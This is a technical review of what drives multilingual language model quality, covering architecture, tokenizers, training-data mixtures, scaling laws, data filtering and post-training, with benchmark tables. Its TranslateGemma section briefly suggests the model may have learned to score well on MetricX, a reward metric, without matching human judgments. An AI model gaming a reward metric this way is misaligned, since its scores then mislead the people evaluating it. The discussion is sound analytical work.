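Before learned routing became common in large models, researchers tried to avoid interference by assigning parameters to languages directly. X-MOD, which Pfeiffer and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a shared body and a small module for each language in every layer. A Finnish sentence passes through only the shared weights and the Finnish modules. Each new language gets its own modules, so the capacity per language stays about the same, and researchers can add languages after pretraining without changing the existing modules.

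Total parameter count is of little help in judging a model that has separate modules for each language. Consider a hypothetical model whose shared body has 1 billion parameters and whose modules add 20 million per language. Going from 100 languages to 200 raises its total from 3 billion parameters to 5 billion, but it still uses only 1.02 billion for any one sentence, and the added 2 billion do nothing for the first 100 languages.

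In 2024, Blevins and colleagues introduced cross-lingual expert language models. They split 16 languages into groups, trained a complete model on each group, and combined the models' predictions. In all 16 languages, the experts predicted text better than a single joint model trained with the same total compute. This supports the view that languages compete for capacity. However, storing several complete models takes much more memory than storing one.

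Most large models now leave the division to a router. Results from Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that this produces something similar to language modules in the first and last layers, without anyone designing them. In the middle layers, models did better when other languages used the same experts as English. This suggests a weakness of fixed modules, because a module that only one language can use prevents such sharing. A module for a language with little text also has little to learn from, whereas a shared expert can learn from every language that uses it.

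### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model has no learned vocabulary. It reads text as the bytes in which computers store it, and since there are only 256 possible bytes, its embedding table is tiny. The table in ByT5, which Google introduced in 2021, has 259 entries, including a few special ones. At a width of 2,048, they would take up about half a million parameters instead of 524 million, which leaves far more of a small model's parameters for its layers.

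The disadvantage is that sequences become much longer, by an amount that varies by language. A basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Hindi character three. Byte-level models therefore still need more computation for some languages than for others.

Altıntaş and colleagues tested how much accuracy their 14 models lost when questions contained typing errors, missing accents, unusual spellings and similar changes. The model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer lost 22% on average, less than nine of the others, and tied for the smallest loss on noisy text in languages other than English. Small errors change a byte-level model's input less. For example, a misplaced space can make Llama 3.2's tokenizer split the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("day count") into gü-ns-ay-ısı, pieces that have little to do with the original words, while a byte-level model still receives nearly the same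 sequence as before.

Model size made much less difference to these losses. In versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters that shared one tokenizer, the average loss was 26%, 26% and 22%. Accuracy on clean questions improved with size, but sensitivity to errors hardly changed. The smallest loss, 17%, came from a model whose tokenizer, TokenMonster, has 32,000 entries and was built from English alone, but that model was less accurate on clean text.

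It is harder to say whether bytes make a model better at languages overall. The 14 models trained on the same number of tokens, so the byte-level one learned from about 100 gigabytes of text, while the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer learned from 471. To match that, the byte-level model would need nearly five times as many tokens and much more compute, so a comparison can't hold both text and compute constant. There seems to be no recent multilingual comparison of large byte-level and subword models trained on equal text.

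### Encoders and decoders

BERT models are encoders, which suit classifying or searching text but not generating it. Most current language models are decoder-only and predict each token from only the text before it. Encoder-decoder models, which are common in translation, process the input with an encoder and generate the output with a decoder.

Multilingual encoders tend to be small, so the embedding table holds a large share of their parameters. Johns Hopkins University's mmBERT, released in 2025, covers more than 1,800 languages with 307 million parameters, of which only 110 million are outside the embedding table. Comparing it with a decoder of the same total size but a smaller vocabulary would be misleading.

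A fair comparison of encoders and decoders requires training both on the same text. Weller and colleagues did this in English in 2025, with pairs of models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoders were better at classification and search, and the decoders were better at generating text. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder, so architecture mattered more on that task than a 2.5-fold difference in size.

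There seems to be no equivalent experiment across many languages. The closest case is in translation. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder-only system and an encoder-decoder system, both built from Llama 3 with the same 256,000-token vocabulary. But the systems also differ in training method and in how many languages they can translate into, about 1,200 for the decoder-only system and 250 for the encoder-decoder, so a difference in their scores could not be attributed to architecture alone.

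## How much depends on the training data?

Tokenizers and layer designs seem to explain only a small part of the gaps between model families, so training text is a more likely cause. Developers decide how much text to use in each language, how often to repeat it, how strictly to filter it and how much of the mixture to give to English. Researchers can vary each of these while keeping the parameter count fixed.

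### Dividing the text between languages

Some languages have far more text available than others. In mC4, Google's multilingual collection of web pages, English has about 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. Training a model on languages in proportion to their available text would include almost no Yoruba, while training it on equal amounts of each would mean repeating the same Yoruba pages thousands of times.

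For years the usual compromise was temperature sampling. If language $l$ makes up a fraction $p_l$ of the available text, its share of the training text is

$$q_l = \frac{p_l^{1/\tau}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 keeps the natural proportions, and higher values make the shares more equal. Multilingual BERT used 1.43, while XLM-R and Google's mT5 used 3.33. At 3.33, English gets only about 31 times as much training text as Yoruba ($92{,}000^{1/3.33} \approx 31$).

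The drawback of sampling small languages more often is that their text gets repeated. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) calculated in *UniMax* that, with mT5's sampling temperature, a trillion-token run repeats the smallest languages' text more than 100 times. Their alternative, also called UniMax, gives languages equal shares but limits the number of passes through each language's text. It starts with the smallest language and divides any unused share equally among the others. Suppose three languages have 10 million, 200 million and 10 billion tokens, the budget is 900 million tokens and the limit is four passes. An equal share would be 300 million, but the smallest language can supply only 40 million, so the other two get 430 million each.

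Chung and colleagues compared UniMax with temperatures of 1 (natural proportions) and 3.33 in models of up to 13 billion parameters. On TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers wrote in nine languages, UniMax had the highest average at all three sizes tested, but the margins could be small. In a longer run at one size, UniMax scored 83.1, against 82.8 for a temperature of 3.33 and 81.2 for natural proportions.

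English made up 47.7% of the training text with natural proportions and 1% with UniMax, but the English score was only about 1% better with natural proportions. The researchers attribute the small difference to transfer from the other languages.

### Repetition does more harm in larger models

With natural proportions, the models predicted Yoruba much less well than English, and making them larger did little to close that gap. A temperature of 3.33 gave the models more Yoruba text but caused overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The smallest of the three models showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one showed a little, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, clearly overfitted. With longer training, even the smallest model overfitted.

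Extra parameters can therefore hurt when a language has little text and the developer repeats it too often. The damage may also spread to other languages. Chung and colleagues cite an experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times did as much harm as halving the model's size. A few repeats seem fairly safe, though. UniMax scored 82.2 with a limit of one pass, 81.5 with five and 81.8 with ten.

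### A scaling law with language shares

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, tried to calculate the best shares. They trained more than 100 models, with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters outside the embeddings, on 23 languages in five groups: Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Indic and Sino-Tibetan. They call these groups families, although the Indic group includes Tamil and three other Dravidian languages, which linguists place in a separate family. Their law for the loss in family $i$ is

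$$L_i = p_i^{-\gamma_i}\,\bigl(E_i + A_i N^{-\alpha_i} + B_i D^{-\beta_i}\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the total number of training tokens and $p_i$ the family's share of them. The other letters are fitted constants. The part in brackets is the loss of a model trained on that family alone, and the factor in front is the penalty for giving some of the training text to other families.

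The exponent $\gamma$ ranged from 0.068 for Germanic to 0.131 for Indic, so doubling a family's share of the training data lowers its loss by about 5% to 9%. With 50 billion training tokens, increasing the parameters 14-fold, from 85 million to 1.2 billion, lowered the loss in Romance languages by 16%. As a rough estimate from the fitted exponent, a model of fixed size would need about nine times the Romance share for the same improvement. For Indic languages, about five times the share would match their gain from the larger model.

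The law implies that a small share of the training data raises the loss by the same percentage at every model size and with any amount of text. That can't be right with unlimited text, because a tenth of it is still unlimited, yet the formula would keep the Romance loss 20% higher at a 10% share than at 100%.

The law also assumes that a family's loss depends only on its own share of the training data. To test this, He and colleagues fixed the Romance share at 20% or 50% and varied how much of the rest was Germanic or Slavic. The Romance loss barely changed. But when they split the Indic languages into two groups, more text in one group lowered the loss in the other. They concluded that there is little transfer between language families.

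But the Romance test only replaces one family's text with another's. The stable loss shows that Germanic and Slavic text are about equally useful for learning Romance languages, which would be true if neither helped or if both helped a lot.

### Do the best shares carry over to larger models?

He et al. say that the training data shares that work best for their 85-million-parameter model also work for models "several orders of magnitude" larger. The larger model in their test has 1.2 billion parameters, about 14 times as many, which is slightly more than one order of magnitude.

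To weigh the families fairly, they divided each family's loss by the loss of an equally large model trained on that family alone, then added up the five ratios. The shares that minimize this sum are approximately

$$p_i \approx \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

Neither $N$ nor $D$ appears in the formula, so under this law the best shares are the same at every size. The claim therefore depends on $\gamma$ staying constant, which it did in their experiments across the sizes and amounts of text they tried.

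They also trained the 1.2-billion-parameter model on the calculated mixture, which gave the Indic languages about 30% of the text. The total was 5.904, compared with 5.946 for equal shares and 5.982 for natural proportions (lower is better), so the calculated mixture improved on equal shares by only 0.7%. For the small model the improvement was 0.3%, or only 0.05% when the researchers added up the five losses without adjusting them. If mixtures this different perform almost equally well, the experiment can't locate the best one very precisely at either size.

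The result is also less likely to hold for languages with little text. He and colleagues chose large groups so that each would have plenty of data. The overfitting in Yoruba appeared only in larger models. Longpre and colleagues cite other studies of language and computer vision models in which the best mix of training data changed with scale.

### Counting text in other languages

Longpre and colleagues used the training runs behind their law for the number of languages to fit a second law, which counts text in other languages as partial substitutes for text in the target language:

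$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

$D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective amount of training text. It combines tokens in the target language ($D_t$), tokens in the three languages that most often appeared with it in the training mixtures ($D_i$), and all remaining tokens ($D_{\text{other}}$). The researchers weighted each of the three languages separately. Each weight $\tau$ gives the value of a token relative to one in the target language. If Spanish had a weight of 0.2 for Portuguese, five Spanish tokens would be worth one Portuguese token.

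The function $S$ reduces the value of repeated text. If a language has $U$ distinct tokens and the model trains on $D$, then

$$S(D) = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } D \le U \\[4pt] U\left[1 + \dfrac{1 - e^{-\lambda (D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right] & \text{if } D > U \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With an invented $\lambda$ of 0.1, five passes through a text are worth 4.3 times its length in new text, 20 passes are worth 9.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 11 times. The curve flattens but never falls, so the law can't reproduce the overfitting that Chung and colleagues saw.

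In many languages, training soon reaches the point where repeating the same text adds little. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion distinct tokens in English, 7.9 billion in Hindi and 770 million in Swahili. Training on 100 billion tokens of Swahili would require about 130 passes through the Swahili text.

### Why other languages matter for estimates of size

To see how well each law predicts new results, Longpre and colleagues fitted it to some of their training runs and tested it on others. They measured the fit with

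$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (L - \hat{L})^2}{\sum (L - \bar{L})^2}$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the predicted loss and $\bar{L}$ the average loss in the test runs. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. A score of −0.99 means that the squared errors are about twice as large as those from guessing the average.

The table gives the results for multilingual training. The Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, has one term for parameters and one for training tokens. The test of model size used models with 660 million and 8 billion parameters, the largest in the study.

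| Law | Random test runs | Held-out model sizes | New language mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, plus all other text | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, plus separate weights for three languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The Chinchilla law predicts larger models fairly well when they are trained on a single language, scoring 0.68 on the same test. It fails in multilingual training because it counts only the tokens in the target language, and ATLAS also fails when it does the same. Adding a single term for all other text raises the score from −0.75 to 0.89. Separate weights for particular languages considerably improve predictions for new mixtures, but not for new model sizes.

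If a scaling law leaves out most of a model's training text, the effect of that text is attributed to other variables, mainly parameter count in these formulas. This probably explains why the narrower laws' predictions are so inaccurate for larger models. Comparisons between released models have the same problem when their training mixtures are unknown.

### Which languages help each other?

Longpre and colleagues also measured how much one language helps or harms another. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of a target language, then trained another on equal parts of that language and a second one until it reached the same loss. If the second language made no difference, the bilingual model would need 84 billion tokens. The transfer score is

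$$\frac{2d - d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

where $d$ is 42 billion and $d_{\text{bi}}$ is the number of tokens the bilingual model needed. Positive scores mean that the second language helped.

Most pairs of languages interfered with each other. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, which correspond to about 94 and 100 billion tokens. Being in the same language family also improved scores, but only some closely related languages helped each other, including Spanish and Portuguese, Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay.

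Outside such groups, help often went only one way. Across all pairs, the correlation between the scores in the two directions was −0.11, so a language that benefits from another doesn't necessarily help it in return. French and Spanish had similar effects on each other, but Chinese and Farsi did not.

English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets, many of them outside its own family. This casts doubt on the assumption that families don't affect each other. Hebrew was in the top five for 11 targets, which is harder to explain. The researchers ran the bilingual experiment only for pairs among ten languages and estimated the other scores from an experiment that needed less compute. The estimates were fairly accurate for the pairs they could check, but none of those pairs included Hebrew.

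Text in other languages can help a language that has little of its own. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, it helped when the target language had only a million tokens and did harm when it had a billion. The negative scores in the bilingual experiment don't contradict this, because all ten languages in it have a lot of text.

### How much English to keep

English usually takes up the largest part of the training data, so developers worry that it crowds out other languages. Foroutan and colleagues varied English's share in the training data of models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on 30 languages. They did this in two ways, which separate the effect of adding English from the effect of removing data in other languages.

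One experiment kept the total at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in the other languages. The loss in those languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40% of the mixture, and then rose. A second experiment kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top. The loss in the other languages hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the mixture and the model was learning from 135 billion extra tokens with no more parameters. The harm in the first experiment therefore came mostly from the missing text, and a larger model would not have replaced that text.

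Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether training alongside a related language helps smaller languages more than training alongside English. They trained models on groups of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages, with English, Russian or both making up a large share of the text. English and Russian worked about equally well up to a share of 50%. Above that, when the smaller languages had very little text, Russian was slightly better. Combining English and Russian gave the lowest loss.

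The order in which models saw the languages mattered little. Some models started with English alone or with a few major languages and added the rest later. Each time new languages were added, the model temporarily got worse at the old ones. By the end of training, the loss in languages other than English was about the same as when all the text was mixed from the start. English improved under some schedules, but mainly because those schedules included more English.

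One result from the same study's experiments on the number of languages fits less neatly. With 25 other languages, English loss was almost the same under natural proportions and temperature sampling, but the average score on English tests was 50.1% with natural proportions and 43.2% with temperature sampling. The researchers suggest that English benefits from the extra German and French under natural proportions, but that benefit should also appear in the loss, and it doesn't. A mixture can evidently change test scores without a matching change in loss.

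### Filtering and data quality

The amount of text that a collection lists for a language can be misleading. Chung and colleagues cite an audit of the mC4 collection that found only 40% of the pages labeled Marathi were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest weren't language at all.

In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built an automatic text-cleaning process that adapts to each language. They tested it by training separate models for nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. All the models had 1.46 billion parameters, and within each comparison only the training text differed.

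The process first identifies the language of each page and discards pages where the classifier is too uncertain. The best cutoff for certainty varied widely between languages, and for Swahili it removed almost 65% of the pages given that label. The process then removes near-duplicates and filters out pages with signs of poor text, such as too much repetition or a lack of common words. The limits for these filters have to differ between languages because words are, for instance, much shorter on average in Chinese than in German.

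Finally, the process adds back some repetition, based on how many copies of each page the researchers had found. In French, the filters most often rejected pages that had no copies or an extremely large number of them. Pages with a moderate number of copies tended to be better, so the process groups pages by number of copies and repeats the best groups up to ten times. Each stage improved the average results, although removing duplicates helped some languages much more than others.

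Models trained on FineWeb2 did better than models trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages. In some languages, models trained on a collection that specialists had built by hand did better still. All the models had the same parameter count, so these gains came from the training data.

However, cleaning can't add variety to data that has little. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of all the combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn much of a language's grammar from such text, but little about subjects the text doesn't cover.

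Better text in one language may also improve a model's performance in others. While developing their Apertus model, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several data mixtures. In one, they replaced 30% of the usual data with English pages selected for educational content. The English score rose from 45.2% to 46.2%, and the multilingual score rose from 44.3% to 44.6%, even though the model saw 30% less text in other languages. The multilingual gain could be chance, but losing that text did no visible harm.

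### Translated and synthetic text

Where original text runs out, developers can translate text from other languages or generate it with a model. This synthetic text may not have the same value as original text. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2022 study of machine translation in which loss scaled with a different exponent for synthetic data. Treating each synthetic token as worth a fixed number of original tokens would therefore be wrong for most sizes.

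Translated test problems in the training data can also make a model look better than it is. When Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked candidate text for post-training, they found hundreds of test problems that differed from the benchmark versions only in language. One math problem was in English in the candidate text and in Urdu in the benchmark. Training on the English version could raise the Urdu score without improving the model's Urdu. A search for matching strings could find such cases because the formulas were identical, but it would probably miss a translated history question.

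### Does wide coverage buy accuracy?

Apertus is a good test of language coverage because its developers published the training data. Both model sizes were trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The large non-English share comes mostly from FineWeb2, with languages in their natural proportions.

Under those proportions, rare languages make up very little of the training data. For 20 major languages, Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the best third of the pages, and later the best tenth. They had no quality filter for the other languages, so they kept a random third and then a random tenth to preserve the proportions. If each stage of training drew on its sources in proportion to their size, Apertus-70B was trained on about half as many tokens in a typical rare language as FineWeb2 contains. Temperature sampling could repeat the text in such a language more than 100 times.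 A few repeats would have given these languages several times as much useful text, with almost no loss to the others.

The table compares the models before post-training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues scored them by the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, so the models didn't have to write an answer in the right format. MMLU is the original English exam. INCLUDE V1, an earlier version of INCLUDE-2.0, covers 44 languages.

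| Model | MMLU | Global MMLU | INCLUDE V1 | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 60.5 | 41.1 | 33.8 | 55.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 61.6 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.9 | 60.3 | 53.9 | 61.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 65.2 | 58.2 | 57.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.7 | 68.2 |

Comparing Apertus-8B with OLMo-2-7B, which learned mainly from English text, suggests that multilingual training data makes a large difference. The two models score almost the same on the English exam, but Apertus-8B scores 21 points higher on INCLUDE V1. They differ in other ways too, but their similar English scores make it unlikely that Apertus-8B is just a better model overall.

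Broad language coverage isn't enough, though. Qwen 2.5 7B comes within a point of Apertus-8B on INCLUDE V1 and beats it on Global MMLU, even though it focuses much more narrowly on major languages. Apertus-70B has the highest score in the table on the common-sense test XCOPA, but on INCLUDE V1 it trails Llama 3.1 70B by 7 points and Qwen 2.5 72B by nearly 13. It is even further behind on the English exam, which again suggests that it lacks factual knowledge.

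These results also help to explain why Apertus-70B scored 16 points below Llama 3.1 70B on INCLUDE-2.0. The gap is less than half as large here, where neither model has to write an answer. The questions differ, but part of the INCLUDE-2.0 gap may well come from post-training or from how the models respond to instructions.

From 8B to 70B parameters, Apertus's INCLUDE V1 score rose by only 2.2 points, while Llama 3.1's rose by 15.3. The training text may be partly responsible, since Apertus excludes sites that opted out of AI crawling, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this removed only about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. They also acknowledge that they did not have time to work out how the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, should vary with model size. A poorly chosen learning rate could have held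 back the 70B model, in which case its scores understate what a model of that size could learn from the same text.

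## How much depends on tuning after pretraining?

Part of the exam gap between Apertus-70B and Llama 3.1 70B may come from post-training, which trains a model to turn what it learned in pretraining into usable answers. Comparing one model before and after tuning also holds size constant.

### What tuning can and cannot change

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining and teaches a model to reply in the language of the question, keep to a format and stop when finished. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. Reasoning training rewards right answers to checkable problems, which encourages the model to work through the steps. In distillation, a student model can learn from the teacher's text as well as the teacher's probabilities.

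The tuning sets in most of the studies below contain a few thousand examples per language, compared with trillions of tokens in pretraining. A set that small can change how a model uses a language it already handles well, but it contains little of the vocabulary, grammar and facts the model would need for a language it handles poorly. Distillation can use far more text, but the teacher model has to be competent in the language.

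Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CM-Align*, tuned three small chat models mostly on the models' own answers. For each of 4,500 math questions, a model wrote 30 answers in English and 30 in each of Chinese, Spanish, French and Russian. The most common English result became the reference. In every language, the researchers then paired an answer that agreed with the reference and one that disagreed. The main part of the training loss for each pair is

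$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model gives an answer probability $\pi$ now and gave it $\pi_0$ before tuning. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Since both answers came from the model itself, it mainly learns to do more reliably what it could already do some of the time.

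After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B's average score across ten languages rose from 58.8% to 65.1% on the translated grade-school problems from the PaLM experiments. Scores improved about as much in the five languages missing from the tuning data as in the five it included. With randomly chosen training pairs, the model scored 58.7%, so extra training alone did not improve the score.

Results in Swahili, one of the languages missing from the tuning examples, depended on what the model had learned before tuning. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 51.2% to 61.2%, while Qwen2.5-3B rose only from 3.2% to 8.0%. The Qwen model scored higher in English, at 81.6% against 71.6%, so it could do the arithmetic. It probably couldn't understand most of the Swahili questions, and tuning on examples in other languages didn't fix that. The experiment didn't test how much tuning on Swahili examples would have helped.

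Gains in programming were larger. After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B solved 47.4% of tasks, up from 29.4%, averaged over instructions in seven languages. This put it ahead of the untuned Llama 3 8B, which solved 38.9%. With German instructions, its score rose from 26.4% to 56.1%, although the tuning data contained no German. The model probably got better at writing code that passes the tests, whatever the language of the request, rather than learning much German.

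### Tuning in more languages

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tuning languages across 220 training runs. They started from versions of Qwen 3 (0.6B, 1.7B and 8B) and Gemma 3 (1B and 4B) that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The two tasks were grade-school math and tool calls, in which the model turns a user's request into a software command and must get the command's name and every argument exactly right.

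Each language contributed translations of the same examples, 10,000 for math and about 3,000 for tool calls. The mixtures had between one and ten languages. The researchers tested the models in English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali and Swahili, and also in Telugu, which was in none of the mixtures.

Adding a single language to English during tuning raised the median score in that language by 9.3 points on tool calls and 8.4 on math. Other non-English languages gained 3.4 points on tool calls and 1.6 on math, while English gained 0.9 and 3.4.

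With more languages in the mixture, most models improved further or held steady. Bengali, Swahili and Telugu kept gaining, while scores leveled off in the languages with plenty of text. The exception was Qwen 3 0.6B on tool calls, where scores rose until the mixture had four languages (five for the low-resource group) and then slipped a little. Dhaliwal and colleagues suspect that the languages interfere with each other because the model has too little capacity, and they advise developers to limit the number of languages for structured tasks in models of up to a billion parameters. That advice is broad, given that it rests on a slight decline in one model on one task, and the same model showed no such decline in math.

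The ten-language mixture also has ten times as many examples as the English one. The extra examples add no new math problems, but the added practice may account for some of the gain. The researchers reduced this problem by letting every run continue for up to six passes through its data and keeping the best version from each.

They then fitted one regression to the results of all the runs. The table converts its coefficients into percentage points of accuracy.

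| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters | +30.2 |
| Qwen 3 instead of Gemma 3 | +26.5 |
| Math instead of tool calls | −20.7 |
| No tuning at all | −11.0 |
| Tested language included in tuning | +8.9 |
| Ten tuning languages instead of one | +3.6 |

The last row comes from a coefficient of 0.053 on $\sqrt{L/10}$, where $L$ is the number of tuning languages. Because of the square root, each extra language adds less than the one before. Going from one language to ten adds $0.053 \times (1 - \sqrt{0.1}) \approx 0.036$, or 3.6 points.

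By these estimates, tuning a model on examples that include the tested language adds about 20 points (11.0 plus 8.9), as much as making the model 4.6 times as large. The difference between the two families is even larger, equivalent to 7.5 times the parameters. Both families received the same tuning data, so tuning did not remove the differences that came from pretraining.

Dhaliwal and colleagues fitted the regression to 70% of the results, and it accounted for 80.5% of the variation in the other 30%. But the split was random, so the same five models appear in both parts, and the 80.5% is weak evidence of how well the regression would predict a sixth model's results. The estimated effect of size also includes any advantage that the larger models got from more pretraining text.

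### Do larger models make better teachers?

Developers often generate tuning data with the largest model available. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a larger teacher helps by replacing Llama 3.2 3B's own answers in the tuning data with answers from two math models, Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B. Llama's average score rose from 65.1% to 68.3% with the 7B teacher and to 67.8% with the 72B teacher. The half-point difference amounts to about a dozen of the 2,500 test questions, so the larger teacher was no better overall. The researchers suspect that having only 4,500 examples per language limited how much any teacher could help, in which case a larger teacher might still be better with more data.

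*Polyglot Teachers* (Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen, 2026) compared ten teacher models in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. Each teacher wrote about 10,000 examples per language, which the researchers used to tune a student model, OLMo 3 7B. A teacher's score combines the quality of its examples, including their variety and fluency, with the student's improvement in math, chat and factual questions. A score of zero is average.

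Among the teacher models, Gemma 3 27B ranked first with 0.73, just ahead of Aya Expanse 32B (0.71). Llama 3.1 70B ranked ninth with 0.14, behind even Gemma 3 4B (0.47). In a regression, neither a teacher's parameter count nor its own benchmark scores significantly predicted how well it taught.

Size may still matter. Within Gemma 3, scores rose from 0.47 at 4B to 0.60 at 12B and 0.73 at 27B, and within Llama 3.1 they rose from −0.36 at 8B to 0.14 at 70B. In the exam results, too, size helped within families but predicted much less between them. The regression had only nine teachers of known size, and its 95% interval for the effect of size, about −0.10 to 0.21 per unit of log parameter count, is wide enough to include a moderately large benefit.

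Measurements of the examples were more useful. Together, their variety, length, fluency and judged quality explained 66% of the variation in student performance in held-out results. Teachers from the student's model family also tended to do well. Qwen 3 8B was the best of 12 teachers for a Qwen 3 8B student, possibly because the two split text into the same tokens.

Miranda and colleagues then applied their advice to Tagalog, a language they had not used to develop that advice. Switching to a teacher from the same model family substantially improved a Gemma 3 4B student. Enlarging the student to 12B and then 27B brought further but smaller gains.

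### TranslateGemma

TranslateGemma is a good test of tuning alone, because Google started from finished Gemma 3 models and did no further pretraining. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the developers tuned the 4B, 12B and 27B models on translations, many of them by the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini wrote 128 versions of each selected text, and the developers kept the one that scored highest on an automatic quality measure. They then used reinforcement learning to reward translations that several automatic judges rated highly. Some of the improvement therefore comes from Gemini's parameters, just as some of Gemma 3's ability comes from its own teacher's.

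The table compares the tuned and untuned models on two automatic measures, MetricX and COMET, averaged over 55 language pairs. It also includes a human error score, based on mistakes that professional translators marked in ten language pairs and shown here as a plain average of the published results. Lower is better for MetricX and the human score, and higher is better for COMET.

| Model | MetricX | COMET | Human error score |
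|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.86 | 81.6 | – |
| TranslateGemma 12B | 3.60 | 83.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.04 | 83.1 | 6.4 |
| TranslateGemma 27B | 3.09 | 84.4 | 5.9 |

On both automatic measures, the tuned 12B model beats the untuned 27B model, so tuning seems to matter more than doubling the size. The translators mostly disagreed, giving the tuned 12B model a worse score than the untuned 27B in seven of the ten pairs, a better one in two and the same in one. Tuning the 27B model lowered its average error score by about 0.6, while going from the tuned 12B to the tuned 27B lowered the score by 2.1. Serbian alone accounts for a third of that 2.1-point drop.

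One likely reason for the disagreement is that MetricX scores were part of the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model may have learned to score well on that metric. That can't be the whole explanation, because the developers did not train on COMET, and COMET ranks the models in the same order as MetricX. The human ratings also cover far fewer language pairs.

Tuning doesn't remove the need for a larger model in weaker languages, either. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) gives the three TranslateGemma models, from smallest to largest, 93.5, 95.7 and 96.4 out of 100 for translating English into Arabic. For Azerbaijani, they get 50.5, 87.6 and 92.7. Size also matters more for Azerbaijani in ordinary Gemma 3 models. In *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), going from 4B to 12B raises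 the COMET score for translating from Chinese by 7.0 points into Azerbaijani and 1.8 into Bulgarian.

### Omnilingual MT

Meta's Omnilingual MT models combine tuning with a lot of extra pretraining. Alastruey and colleagues took 1B, 3B and 8B Llama 3 models, enlarged their vocabulary and continued pretraining for up to 50,000 steps on documents and translations in more than a thousand languages. They then applied instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

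They report that all sizes match or exceed a 70-billion-parameter Llama at translation. The table shows scores for translation into English on BOUQuET, a test set covering 275 languages. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the wording matches a human translation. The rows group languages by how much translated text exists for them.

| Translated text | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Omnilingual MT 1B | Omnilingual MT 8B |
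|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 61.0 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| Middle | 39.8 | 47.6 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Low | 27.5 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Very low | 21.6 | 26.2 | 24.1 | 27.6 |
| Zero | 20.6 | 24.0 | 19.9 | 21.6 |
| Average | 32.1 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 40.6 |

The claim holds for the 1B model only on average. It beats the 70B Llama in the middle and low groups but falls behind in languages with the most translated text and in those with the least. The same is true when it translates from English. In the "zero" group, where there was almost no text to add, even the 8B model does worse than the 70B Llama in both directions. Specialization evidently helped most in languages with a fair amount of text that Llama's training had underused.

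Size also matters within the Omnilingual family. Averaged over both directions, the 1B model scores 33.5, the 3B 36.2 and the 8B 36.7. Alastruey and colleagues note that the 1B model lags most in the hardest languages, perhaps because it has too few parameters to learn efficiently from very little text.

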